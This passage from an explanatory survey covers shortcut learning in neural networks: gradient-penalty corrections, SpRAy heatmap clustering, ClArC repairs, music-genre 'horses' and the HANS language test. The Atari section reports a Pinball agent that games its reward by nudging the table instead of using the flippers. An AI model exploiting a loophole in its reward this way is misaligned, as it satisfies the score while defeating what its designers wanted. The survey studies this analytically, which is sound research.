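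The gradient penalty lowered the AUC to 0.75. This comparison may be unfair, because the penalty needs the gradient of a gradient, which takes much more memory. Rieger and colleagues therefore had to train that network on small batches and could not try many settings. CDEP does not need this second gradient, and it can be used to adjust only the last layers of an existing network.

### Diseased leaves and the jelly beneath them

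Schramowski and colleagues applied the gradient penalty to a shortcut that had arisen in scientific work. They photographed leaf discs from healthy sugar beet plants and from plants infected with a fungus that causes leaf spots. The discs lay on agar, a nutrient jelly. Of the 2,410 images, 504 showed healthy leaves. About half of the infected leaves had visible spots.

One network used ordinary colour images, and another used hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light, including some that people cannot see. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected leaves. Guessing would score 50%, while the colour network scored 89% and the hyperspectral network 99%.

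The second score seemed too good for such a difficult task. Heatmaps showed that the hyperspectral network recognised infected samples by the agar, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that agar under infected leaves reflected light differently from agar under healthy ones.

A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so the researchers masked everything except the leaf. They retrained the networks with a version of Ross and colleagues' loss that penalises gradients in the last convolutional layer rather than at the pixels. To test the correction, they replaced the background of the hyperspectral test images with a uniform average.

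| Balanced accuracy, Schramowski and colleagues | No correction | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Colour, original images | 89% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, original images | 99% | 95% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to its own average | 81% | 87% |
| Hyperspectral, background set to the whole-image average | 50% | 82% |

Using the agar improves accuracy on the original images, so the fall from 99% to 95% is no reason to prefer the uncorrected network. The last two rows are better evidence. With one kind of replaced background, the uncorrected network did no better than chance, while the corrected one still scored 82%. The corrected network had therefore learned much more from the leaves, although its fall from 95% suggests that it still relied partly on the background or that the editing itself made the images harder to classify.

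The correction worked less well for the colour network. The researchers tried values of λ₁ from 0.1 to 1,000, but none made the network ignore the background completely. They suggest this is because colour images contain too little information about the leaf itself.

They chose λ₁ by looking at the heatmaps of the retrained networks. This avoids relying on a validation set that contains the shortcut, but it is partly circular because training had directly penalised the gradients used to make those heatmaps.

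Schramowski and colleagues also returned to the copyright tag. They trained VGG16 to distinguish horses, cats, birds, buses and dogs in PASCAL VOC pictures, and the network's explanations for horses highlighted the tag. After they masked the tag and retrained the network, the highlight disappeared and test accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. Only some of the horse pictures have a tag, so losing this cue may not explain the whole fall. They didn't report adding the tag to other pictures or deleting it, so the explanations are the only evidence that the network had stopped using the tag.

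### How a model can satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut

An input gradient describes only the effect of a very small change in an input. A model can therefore have a gradient of zero at every training example and still respond to a large change in the same input. In Decoy MNIST, the training swatches have ten shades, 25 units apart. Suppose a network's output were constant around each of these shades but changed steeply between them. A slight change in shade would not affect any training prediction, so the right-reasons term would be zero, but the network could still predict every label from the swatch.

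Heo, Piratla and colleagues made this objection precise in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023). They studied a Gaussian process, a model that assigns probabilities to functions, with one relevant input and one shortcut. They required the function's gradient with respect to the shortcut to be zero at every training point, but the output could still change when the shortcut changed. They derived a lower bound on this change, proportional to how far the shortcut moved and to how rapidly the functions could vary.

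The penalty therefore works reliably only when the model is very smooth, as it is under strong weight decay. Heo and colleagues also saw this in a small neural network. Without weight decay, the boundary between the classes did not depend on the shortcut near each training point but curved between the points. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary. But weight decay smooths the model's response to every input, including the relevant ones.

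They also made Decoy MNIST harder by putting the decoy in half of the image and randomly swapping its position with the digit's. In the test images, the decoy indicated a wrong digit. Accuracy was 15.1% without correction and 72.5% with the gradient penalty. The penalty made the network's gradients on the decoy tiny, but they were still about a quarter as large as those on the digit, so it had evidently made the network less sensitive to everything.

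Heo and colleagues instead train the network to give the right answer even when the masked pixels change. For each image, the procedure searches for the change, up to a set size, that most damages the prediction, then trains the network on the changed image. This method alone scored about 68%, because half an image has far too many possible changes to search thoroughly. Combined with the gradient penalty, it reached 96.9%.

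These figures may be better than a developer would get in practice, because Heo and colleagues chose their settings using validation images in which the decoy also indicated a wrong digit. A developer who had such images could simply train on them.

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, kept the penalty on gradients but applied it to a whole neighbourhood of each example. Their term is the largest masked gradient that occurs anywhere within a distance ε:

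max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖

Here m is the mask, ξ is a change to the input, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so only masked inputs change. If the largest gradient is small, the output cannot change much anywhere in the neighbourhood. For the staircase network, a neighbourhood that reached from one shade to the next would include a steep part, so the penalty would be large.

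Finding the gradient's exact maximum is impractical for a real network. Ghitu and colleagues tried random sampling, a guided search for the steepest point, and interval arithmetic, which calculates an upper limit on the gradient. The first two methods can miss the steepest point. Interval arithmetic avoids this but overestimates the gradient, and Ghitu and colleagues report results for it only on their smaller image tasks.

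On Decoy MNIST, interval arithmetic raised accuracy to 97.0%, from 92.2% with the original penalty. Penalising SmoothGrad's averaged gradients raised it to 93.3%. On film reviews with a planted shortcut, the guided search scored 86.8%, compared with 71.4% for the original penalty.

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) reported better results for the original penalty. On its version of Decoy MNIST, a network trained with the penalty reached 98.8% accuracy, the same as one trained without decoys. The difference between the studies shows how much the result depends on the set-up.

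| Accuracy on versions of Decoy MNIST | No correction | Gradient penalty | CDEP | Best later method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | 55% | about 96% | – | – |
| Rieger and colleagues | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.2% | – |
| *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* | 78.9% | 98.8% | 97.1% | – |
| Heo and colleagues, harder version | 15.1% | 72.5% | 14.5% | 96.9% |
| Ghitu and colleagues | 63.9% | 92.2% | – | 97.0% |

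The objection is therefore correct in principle, but it matters much more when the shortcut fills half the image and moves around than when it is a small swatch in a corner, where it matters little. In tests by Heo and colleagues, CDEP did well on the easy versions and failed completely on the hard one, although their set-up differed from the one CDEP's inventors used.

Results on the skin photographs are less encouraging. Rieger and colleagues found that the gradient penalty did harm, while *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* reports almost no effect. Heo and colleagues found that the penalty raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 67.1% but lowered accuracy on cancerous lesions from 79.6% to 63.2%. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, because no cancerous lesion had a patch, and a network that treats a missing patch as a sign of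 cancer gets many of those photographs right for the wrong reason.

A mask cannot mark the absence of a patch, just as LIME could not highlight the absence of snow. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that the masks do not cover every shortcut in this dataset. Their combined method did better than the gradient penalty on both groups, scoring 69.6% on harmless lesions without a patch and 70.4% on cancerous ones, but it still missed more cancers than the uncorrected network.

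Ghitu and colleagues report larger gains on the same photographs. They measured accuracy on the group of images that each network classified least accurately. This accuracy was 51.7% without correction, 63.0% with the original penalty and 78.2% with random sampling over the neighbourhood. On the sugar beet leaves, it was 64.8% with the original penalty and 82.3% with interval arithmetic. Results on the leaves also varied much more between runs with the original penalty, which had a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, compared with about one for interval arithmetic.

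Their method also needed fewer masks. It remained effective when only 20% of the training images had one, and the quality of the masks mattered more than their number. Fewer masks mean less work, but someone still has to recognise the shortcut before drawing any.

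## Searching a whole dataset for hidden strategies

Shortcuts are hard to find in a large dataset because a person would have to inspect thousands of heatmaps for every classifier. That takes too long, and a small sample can miss a shortcut that only a few pictures contain. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead. If a classifier recognises horses in several ways, each way should produce its own recurring pattern in the heatmaps.

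### How SpRAy groups heatmaps

SpRAy usually examines one class at a time:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture with LRP.
2. Shrink the maps to the same size. Lapuschkin and colleagues added up the relevance within each cell of a 20 × 20 grid, and found similar results with grids from 5 × 5 to 50 × 50.
3. Link each map to the k maps most similar to it, where k is the logarithm of the number of maps. This produces a similarity graph.
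4. Compute the graph's eigenvalues, a list of numbers that indicates how many separate clusters the graph has.
5. Assign the maps to clusters with an ordinary clustering algorithm, and show the clusters to a person.

The eigenvalues are easiest to understand with a small example. Suppose a horse classifier produces six heatmaps, three with relevance on the horse (H1 to H3) and three with relevance on the copyright tag (T1 to T3). Each map has two nearest neighbours. For five of the maps, both neighbours belong to the same group, but T1's neighbours are T2 and H3. SpRAy links two maps if either is a neighbour of the other, which gives this similarity matrix W:

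| | H1 | H2 | H3 | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **H1** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **H2** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **H3** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **T1** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **T2** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **T3** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The next step is to compute the graph Laplacian, L = D − W, where D is a matrix with each map's number of links on its diagonal. If each map i has a number xᵢ, then

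xᵀLx = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², added up over all linked pairs.

This sum is small when linked maps have similar numbers. The smallest eigenvalue of L is always 0, because the sum is zero when all the maps have the same number. The second eigenvalue is the smallest possible sum when the numbers average zero and their squares add up to 1. If the graph has two unconnected groups, all the maps in one group can share a positive number and all the maps in the other a negative one. Linked maps then have equal numbers, so the second eigenvalue is also 0.

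Without the link between H3 and T1, the six eigenvalues would be 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. With it, they are 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The jump from 0.44 to 3 is called an eigengap, and the two small eigenvalues before it indicate two clusters. The eigenvector for the second eigenvalue has one entry per map, and the entries are proportional to 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1. Their signs separate the horse maps from the tag maps despite the link. If every map were linked to every other, the eigenvalues would be 0 followed by five 6s, which would indicate a single cluster.

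Real clusters can overlap too much for this to work. Lapuschkin and colleagues demonstrated the problem using points drawn from four bell curves. The eigengap indicated four clusters when the curves were narrow, but it disappeared when the curves overlapped heavily. For the photographs, the researchers used a normalised version of L to compare classes of different sizes.

### Four ways to recognise a horse

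For the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps, the eigenvalues had clear gaps after the third and fourth. The clusters showed four strategies:

- relevance on the horse and its rider
- relevance on the copyright tag in portrait pictures
- relevance on the copyright tag in landscape pictures
- relevance on wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding event

The tag probably formed two clusters because shrinking portrait and landscape pictures to the same square grid distorts them differently. Lapuschkin and colleagues write that SpRAy produced this summary "without any human interaction", but SpRAy does not name the clusters, so a person had to look at the pictures to recognise a tag or a hurdle.

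When the researchers clustered the pictures rather than their heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, so the pictures formed only one main group. The tag covers too few pixels to make two photographs look alike, but it dominates their heatmaps if the classifier relies on it. The deep network's horse heatmaps also formed one group.

SpRAy also helped choose which classes to inspect. Ranking the Fisher vector classifier's 20 classes by the second eigenvalue put horses first and boats second. Horses had been only eighth on the outside-inside relevance ratio. But the researchers already knew about the tag when they designed SpRAy, so finding it again was a check that the method worked.

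The researchers also sorted the horse pictures by visible features and measured how many horses each classifier recognised in each group. The Fisher vector classifier recognised considerably more horses in pictures with a tag, while the network was largely unaffected. Both did better on pictures with hurdles, but the network's heatmaps showed relevance on the horses and the riders' knees rather than the hurdles. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network apparently recognised that pose easily. A difference in accuracy can therefore point to a feature that only accompanies the one the classifier uses.

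### Aeroplanes and the edges of the picture

SpRAy led to a discovery about the deep network that had seemed to rely on the objects themselves. There were several unusually large gaps between the eigenvalues for its aeroplane heatmaps. One small cluster contained pictures in which the relevance was on the top and bottom edges.

The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers padded each photograph into a square by repeating the pixels at its edge. When a photograph showed an aeroplane in a clear sky, this added uniform blue strips at the top and bottom. Such strips were much more common for aeroplanes than for other classes, so the network learned to use them to identify aeroplanes.

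Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the repeated pixels with mirrored parts of the photograph, random noise, a random plain colour, or sky blue. They also tried cropping the photograph to a square, which needs no strips. On average, every alternative lowered the aeroplane score of pictures that contained aeroplanes. Random noise lowered it most and sky blue least.

The researchers repeated the test on pictures without aeroplanes. Mirroring, cropping and noise lowered the aeroplane score, but plain strips of a suitable colour raised it. This is strong evidence that the network responded to the strips, since there was no aeroplane for the editing to make easier or harder to see. The effect was larger for strips at the top and bottom than at the sides. The paper reports average changes in the score but not how many predictions changed, so the practical harm is unclear.

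Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. The outside-inside ratio had not revealed it either, because the network mainly recognised aeroplanes by their shape, so its ratio for them was among its lowest. As with the tag, the class average hid a small group of unusual pictures, which clustering can separate.

Clustering can miss a shortcut that a classifier uses in every picture of a class, because the heatmaps may all look alike and form one cluster, just as they would for a sound classifier. The Fisher vector classifier's use of plain sky to recognise aeroplanes is a partial example. Lapuschkin and colleagues could see it when they looked closely at a map of the clustered pictures, but it was less apparent in the eigenvalues.

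The copyright tag that the Fisher vector classifier learned was in the original photographs, but the researchers introduced the edge strips when they prepared the data, so nobody could have found them by inspecting the original collection. Heatmaps could reveal the strips because they are computed from the input the network received.

### Pinball and Breakout

The 2019 paper also applied LRP to networks that play Atari video games. Such a network, called an agent, receives the last four frames of the screen and estimates the long-term score that would follow from each possible action. It learns by playing, with the game's score as its only reward.

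In *Video Pinball*, the agent scored higher than human players, but the heatmaps showed almost no relevance on the flippers, the paddles that keep the ball in play. The agent instead moved the ball by nudging the table. It first steered the ball through a target at the upper right four times, which earned an extra ball. It then bounced the ball through a target at the upper left for as long as it could. Nudging too hard causes a tilt, which ends play with that ball, but the agent had learned to stay below the limit.

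The heatmaps also showed that the agent followed icons at the bottom of the screen that count the passes through the first target. After the fourth pass, the relevance shifted from the icons to the target on the left. Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that it would be much harder to tell from watching the game that the agent ignores the flippers. Counting its button presses would probably have revealed this too, but not its use of the icons.

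In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. An efficient strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side of the wall, so that the ball gets behind it and breaks many bricks without the player's help. To find out when agents learn this, the researchers saved a copy of the network after each of 200 training periods and measured the relevance of the ball, the paddle and the tunnel:

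r = (relevance on the object / total relevance) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

A value of 1 means the object's pixels are as relevant as the average pixel. All the copies received the same 500 recorded game states, so differences between them came from the network, not from how well it played. Over six training runs, the ball became relevant first and the paddle soon afterwards. Relevance on the tunnel began to grow after about 40 periods and levelled off around the 80th. Input gradients were never large on the tunnel, so they did not show this change.

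When the Breakout agent lost a ball with the paddle at the side of the screen, it kept trying to move further in the same direction and never pressed the button that starts a new ball. It continued playing only because the set-up replaced 10% of its actions with random ones. The agent had learned to press the button early in training, but it rarely lost a ball late in the game and had not learned what to do when that happened.

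Lapuschkin and colleagues class the Pinball strategy as undesired behaviour, along with reliance on the copyright tag and the aeroplane strips. They attribute the Pinball strategy to a loophole in the game, the tag to an artefact in the dataset, and the strips to an artefact of training. They also consider whether the Pinball agent is cheating, and answer that it plays within the rules and maximises its reward as intended.

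Exploiting a game rule is a different fault from exploiting a dataset artefact. The horse classifier was trained for the right task, labelling pictures correctly, but its training and test pictures misrepresented the world, so its test score overstated how well it would recognise other horses. More varied pictures could correct this. The Pinball agent's score was accurate, because it could earn those points in that game. If its makers wanted it to play with the flippers, their mistake was to reward only points. They would have to change the reward or the tilt rule, since more hours of the same game would not change the agent.

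With both faults, a high score can hide behaviour that fails when conditions change. A game update with a stricter limit on nudging could ruin the agent's strategy, just as a new set of photographs could make the horse classifier fail. But the Breakout tunnel exploits the game's rules too, and human players also use it. Whether such a strategy is a fault depends on what people wanted from the agent, which a heatmap cannot show.

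### Searching ImageNet and suppressing what turns up

In the original SpRAy, a person compares the eigenvalues of every class, which is practical for 20 classes but not for the 1,000 in ImageNet. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, a paper first released in December 2019, added a score that ranks the classes automatically. They cluster each class's heatmaps several times, with different numbers of clusters. For each clustering, they measure how far apart the clusters are compared with the spread inside them. The class's score, τ, is the average of these measurements:

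τ = (1/|K|) · Σ R(C), added up over all clusterings C in the set K

R(C) is the separability of one clustering. A high τ suggests that the classifier treats some pictures of the class very differently from the rest, so a person should check that class first. A high score does not prove that the classifier uses a shortcut, since two kinds of legitimate evidence can also form separate clusters.

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* also proposed ways to repair the classifier, called Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). The simplest repair is to delete every picture containing the shortcut and retrain, but this wastes useful data and can take substantial resources. Anders and colleagues also doubted that penalizing a model's explanations reliably corrects the model, because other researchers had manipulated models to produce arbitrary heatmaps without changing their predictions.

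ClArC works on a hidden layer, where the network represents each picture as a list of numbers called activations. It requires two sets of pictures from one class, one with the shortcut and one without. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations of the two sets, and its weights give a direction v, called a concept activation vector, along which the shortcut changes the activations. TCAV, which produced the concept scores in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, also uses concept activation vectors.

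Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) then inserts an extra step after that layer, which changes the activations a of every picture:

h(a) = (I − vvᵀ)a + vvᵀz

Here v has length 1, I is the identity matrix, and z is the average activation of the pictures without the shortcut. The formula replaces the part of a that lies along v with the corresponding part of z, and leaves the rest unchanged. In a layer with two units, if v = (1, 0) and z = (1, 3), a tagged picture's activations change from (5, 2) to (1, 2). The later layers then receive about the same value along v whether or not the picture has a tag.

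Augmentative ClArC (A-ClArC) adds the shortcut to pictures of all classes and continues training, so that the shortcut no longer helps predict the label. In a hidden layer, A-ClArC can use the same formula, but z is the average of the pictures that do contain the shortcut. Adding a shortcut can be easier than removing one, because an opaque watermark destroys the pixels beneath it. P-ClArC avoids retraining in principle, but it assumes that the network represents everything else in directions at right angles to v. If the directions for "tag" and "horse" overlap, suppressing the tag also removes some of the evidence for horses.

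Later variants try to limit this harm. Delzer and Bender describe Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC), which Dreyer and colleagues proposed in 2024. It retrains the network with a penalty on its sensitivity along v:

penalty = (∇ₐ[m · f(a)] · v)²

The gradient ∇ₐ measures how the network's output f(a) changes with the activations, and m gives each class a weight. The penalty resembles the one Ross and colleagues placed on input gradients, but it uses a direction in a hidden layer instead of a mask on the picture, so it could apply to a shortcut such as colour, which occupies the same pixels as the object. Setting a class's weight to zero leaves that class uncorrected, which helps when a feature is a shortcut for one class and real evidence for another. Reactive ClArC, also from 2024, suppresses the direction only under certain conditions, to do less damage to features the task needs.

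Other researchers have used SpRAy in new settings. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied it to brain scans, clustering both the scans and their heatmaps. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* used SpRAy as a baseline for its own method of detecting the Chinese watermarks on ImageNet's carton pictures. It also made the network rely less on the watermarks by adjusting the "carton" score for their excess relevance.

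### Testing search and repair with few exceptions

In a 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could supply the shortcut labels that most repair methods need. They used five two-class image datasets and deliberately difficult conditions.

| Dataset | What the network should use | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small red square | Brightness of the background |
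| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person has blond hair | The person's gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | Layers of cells around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

They made two versions of each of the first four datasets, each with 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class had the shortcut and 98% of the other did not. The exceptions in each class made up 1% of the data, or eight training pictures and two validation pictures. In the asymmetric version, half of one class had the shortcut, and only the other class had such rare exceptions. Follicles was too small to adjust this way, so they used its 1,507 pictures unchanged. Its smallest group was about 8% of the data.

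They trained one ResNet-18, a common type of network, on each of the nine versions. The test sets contained enough exceptions to measure accuracy separately in all four groups (each class with and without the shortcut). Their main measure was the average of these four accuracies. On symmetric Squares, the uncorrected network classified 97.5% of the validation pictures correctly, but its average group accuracy on the test set was 51.1%, about the same as guessing.

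Delzer and Bender then compared P-ClArC and RR-ClArC with three other repairs:

- Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) retrains the network's last layer on a small set with equally many pictures from each group.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) trains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups it handles worst.
- Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) alters a picture until the network changes its answer, then asks a teacher whether the correct answer has changed too. If it has not, the altered picture joins the training data with its original label.

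CFKD needs no labels for the shortcut. With true labels for the other four methods, the average group accuracies were as follows:

| Version (%) | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
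| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| **Mean** | **64.7** | **84.1** | **78.9** | **75.2** | **71.3** | **68.8** |

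CFKD did best on six of the nine versions, but it was taught by a second network, trained on balanced data without the shortcut, which stood in for a human expert. The other methods had no such teacher, although they did receive the group labels. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. On asymmetric Camelyon17, CFKD did not improve the average, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Delzer and Bender could not work out why, because judging the altered tissue pictures takes expert knowledge.

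The test conditions were unusually hard for DFR. The recommended procedure is to retrain on pictures the network has not seen, but here DFR had only 32 of the original training pictures on every version except Follicles. The network usually classified these perfectly, so there was almost no error to correct. On Follicles, DFR had 372 pictures and came second.

### Why SpRAy's labels fell short

SpRAy produced usable labels for only five of the nine versions. Both versions of CelebA Blond failed, as did asymmetric Smiling and symmetric Camelyon17. (The study's text names symmetric Smiling as a failure, but its tables report results for that version.) Using SpRAy's labels gave these average group accuracies:

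| Version (%) | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 86.8 | 76.1 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 90.4 | 76.2 | 76.8 | 68.8 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.0 | 64.6 | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.8 | 76.5 | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 68.8 | 78.3 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| **Mean** | **63.7** | **75.8** | **74.3** | **70.2** | **65.7** |
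| **Mean with true labels** | **63.7** | **79.1** | **77.6** | **71.0** | **69.6** |

The methods lost between about one and four percentage points on average, so imperfect labels still allowed some repair. But these averages exclude the four versions where SpRAy failed completely. RR-ClArC also became erratic, and on Follicles it did worse than no correction.

The quality of the labels depended heavily on the shortcut. On symmetric Squares, SpRAy found all ten exceptions in one class and nine of the ten in the other, and it wrongly included only two other pictures. On symmetric Smiling, it put 30 pictures of people who were not smiling into the group of exceptions, but only six belonged there.

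Rarity is only part of the explanation. About a fifth of the PASCAL horse pictures had a copyright tag, usually in the same corner, while Delzer and Bender's classes had ten exceptions among 500 pictures, which may be too few to form a consistent pattern. But in the class of asymmetric Camelyon17 where each hospital supplied 250 pictures, only 71% and 65% of the pictures in SpRAy's two groups belonged there.

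The kind of shortcut also mattered. A tag is either present or absent, but the watermark in Smiling appeared in every picture and varied only in opacity. Gender is even more complicated because a network can infer it from hair, eyebrows, make-up, a beard or the shape of the chin, so two pictures can involve the same shortcut and have quite different heatmaps.

SpRAy also grouped pictures by features nobody had meant to study. On Camelyon17, it separated a few pictures with a black bar across them, all from one class. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped people by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these as failures because they needed labels for hospital and gender. But the black bar and the background may have been real shortcuts that arose by chance in these small samples, in which case SpRAy was working as intended. The study could not test this because it had no labels for these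 features.

Even the successful labels took much trial and error. The researchers computed relevance in hidden layers, where overlapping features are easier to separate, but the best layer varied. An intermediate layer worked best for the simple background of Squares, while a layer near the end was usually best for the other datasets. The clarity of the heatmaps did not reliably predict whether the clusters would be useful, and sometimes poor-looking heatmaps worked well. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so the researchers drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the pictures.

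Labelling errors then made it harder to choose the best repaired network. When a rare group has only two validation pictures, one mistake changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. On symmetric Smiling, one of the 20 highest-ranked RR-ClArC networks trained with SpRAy's labels would have done almost as well as the best network trained with true labels, but the mislabelled validation pictures led the researchers to choose a worse one. On Follicles, choosing by validation accuracy with SpRAy's labels was about as good as choosing at random.

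Delzer and Bender knew throughout which shortcut they were looking for and could tell when a set of clusters matched it. They doubt that someone without this knowledge could have obtained the same labels.

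## How heatmap checks and the name "Clever Hans" spread

Lapuschkin and colleagues put Clever Hans in the title of their 2019 paper, but researchers had already compared machine learning to the horse several years earlier. The comparison came from music research, which used altered recordings as evidence rather than heatmaps. The name later spread to biology, chemistry and speech research, often without the heatmaps.

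### "Horses" in music classification

According to *Validity in Music Information Research Experiments* (2023), Bob Sturm argued in 2013 that accuracy alone cannot show whether a system recognises musical genre or relies on irrelevant features of the recordings. In *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"* (2014), Sturm used "horse" for a system that appears to perform a remarkable human feat but works by using irrelevant characteristics. He took the name from Clever Hans and modelled two experiments on the ones that had exposed Hans. He found that three leading music systems earned excellent scores without using musical knowledge.

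In *The "Horse" Inside*, Sturm (2016) examined one system in much more detail. This deep network sorted ballroom music into seven dances, including waltz, tango and cha cha, and labelled 190 of 206 test recordings correctly. The dataset's makers wanted to test whether systems could recognise rhythmic patterns, but the dances also differ in tempo, so a system could do well by estimating the speed of the music.

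To find out which cue the network used, Sturm changed either the pitch or the tempo of the test recordings while keeping the other fixed. Sturm increased each change in steps of 1% until the network gave a wrong answer. Pitch changes of up to 16% had little effect. Tempo changes of about 5% reduced the network's accuracy to chance, although they change the length of a 30-second recording by only 1.5 seconds and do not turn a waltz into a different dance.

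By changing only the tempo, Sturm could also make the network give every cha cha recording in the test set four different wrong labels:

| Tempo of the altered cha cha recordings (beats per minute) | Network's answer |
|---|---|
| 95–96.5 | Rumba |
| 129–130.5 | Tango |
| 139.7–143.7 | Waltz |
| 144.5–147.5 | Samba |

The network even gave confident answers for artificial recordings of only noise bursts at a steady rate. Stressing every third burst, as in a waltz, did not make it favour "waltz".

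The network was less fragile than its fall to chance suggests, because Sturm searched for a damaging change separately for each recording. In a broader test with 32 tempo changes of up to 15%, the network still labelled about 66% of the altered waltzes and 47% of the altered cha chas correctly. But the contrast between tempo and pitch is good evidence that the network relied on timing, and the cha cha results make it unlikely that the network had learned the dance's rhythm.

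Sturm's *How music listening programs can be easily fooled* describes another test, of a system that recognised ten music genres with 82% accuracy. A program composed random pieces, and Sturm kept those that the system confidently labelled as perfect examples of a genre. Human listeners could not recognise any of the genres in these pieces.

In *Analysing Scattering-Based Music Content Analysis Systems*, Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Maruri-Aguilar found that genre classifiers that had done well on GTZAN, a standard music collection, were using inaudible sound as a shortcut. They examined how the systems turned sound into numbers and found that some of the numbers described frequencies below 20 Hz, which people cannot hear. They used a simple decision tree to show that these numbers helped to identify the genre. When they weakened the inaudible sound in the test recordings, the original systems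 made more errors.

In a conference discussion, *On horses in MIR*, Sturm (2014) argued that a horse is not always a failure, because a system's usefulness depends on whether it meets the needs of a particular application. For example, a program that recognises dances by tempo might be good enough to sort a dance school's music. Thibault Langlois replied that the datasets were the main problem, and suggested training systems on a large separate collection and using the standard dataset only for testing.

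### The name reaches image classification

The 2016 paper on the copyright tag described the classifier as relying on context, and its title did not mention Clever Hans. The 2019 paper called the same classifier a Clever Hans predictor and also presented newer examples and SpRAy.

Hernández-Orallo soon connected this work with the earlier research on music in *Gazing into Clever Hans machines* (2019), a commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that cited Sturm's 2014 paper, the 2019 paper and LIME. Hernández-Orallo compared the new explanation tools with the way people follow one another's gaze to infer intentions.

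The researchers' institutions publicised the name more widely. The Singapore University of Technology and Design's press release *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?* (2019) told the story of the horse and described a system that recognised ships by water and trains by rails. It quoted Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-wrote the paper, as saying it was "quite conceivable" that about half of the AI systems in use relied on Clever Hans strategies. Bernstein Network's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), the English text from Berlin, gave the figure in the same remark as "as many as half".

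Müller's figure was a guess, since the paper covered a few image classifiers and game-playing agents, which cannot support an estimate for AI systems in general. The press releases also reported that the older system classified images mainly by context. That is fair for boats, but the paper's outside-inside relevance ratios do not support it for most other classes.

Müller was also harsher than Sturm about such systems, calling them useless in practice and dangerous in medicine. The two were partly thinking of different uses. A music program that relies on tempo may annoy its users, while a medical system that relies on an irrelevant cue may miss a disease.

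### Language research in 2019

Language researchers drew the same comparison. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They suspected that models were using a simple rule that the second sentence follows if it contains only words from the first. This rule works for most of the standard training examples. But "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", even though the first sentence contains every word of the second.

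They built a test set of sentence pairs on which this rule and two related ones often fail, and named it HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). Models that had done well on the standard test, including Google's language model BERT, did very poorly on HANS. The researchers started with a guess about the shortcut and wrote examples that would expose it, so they did not need heatmaps.

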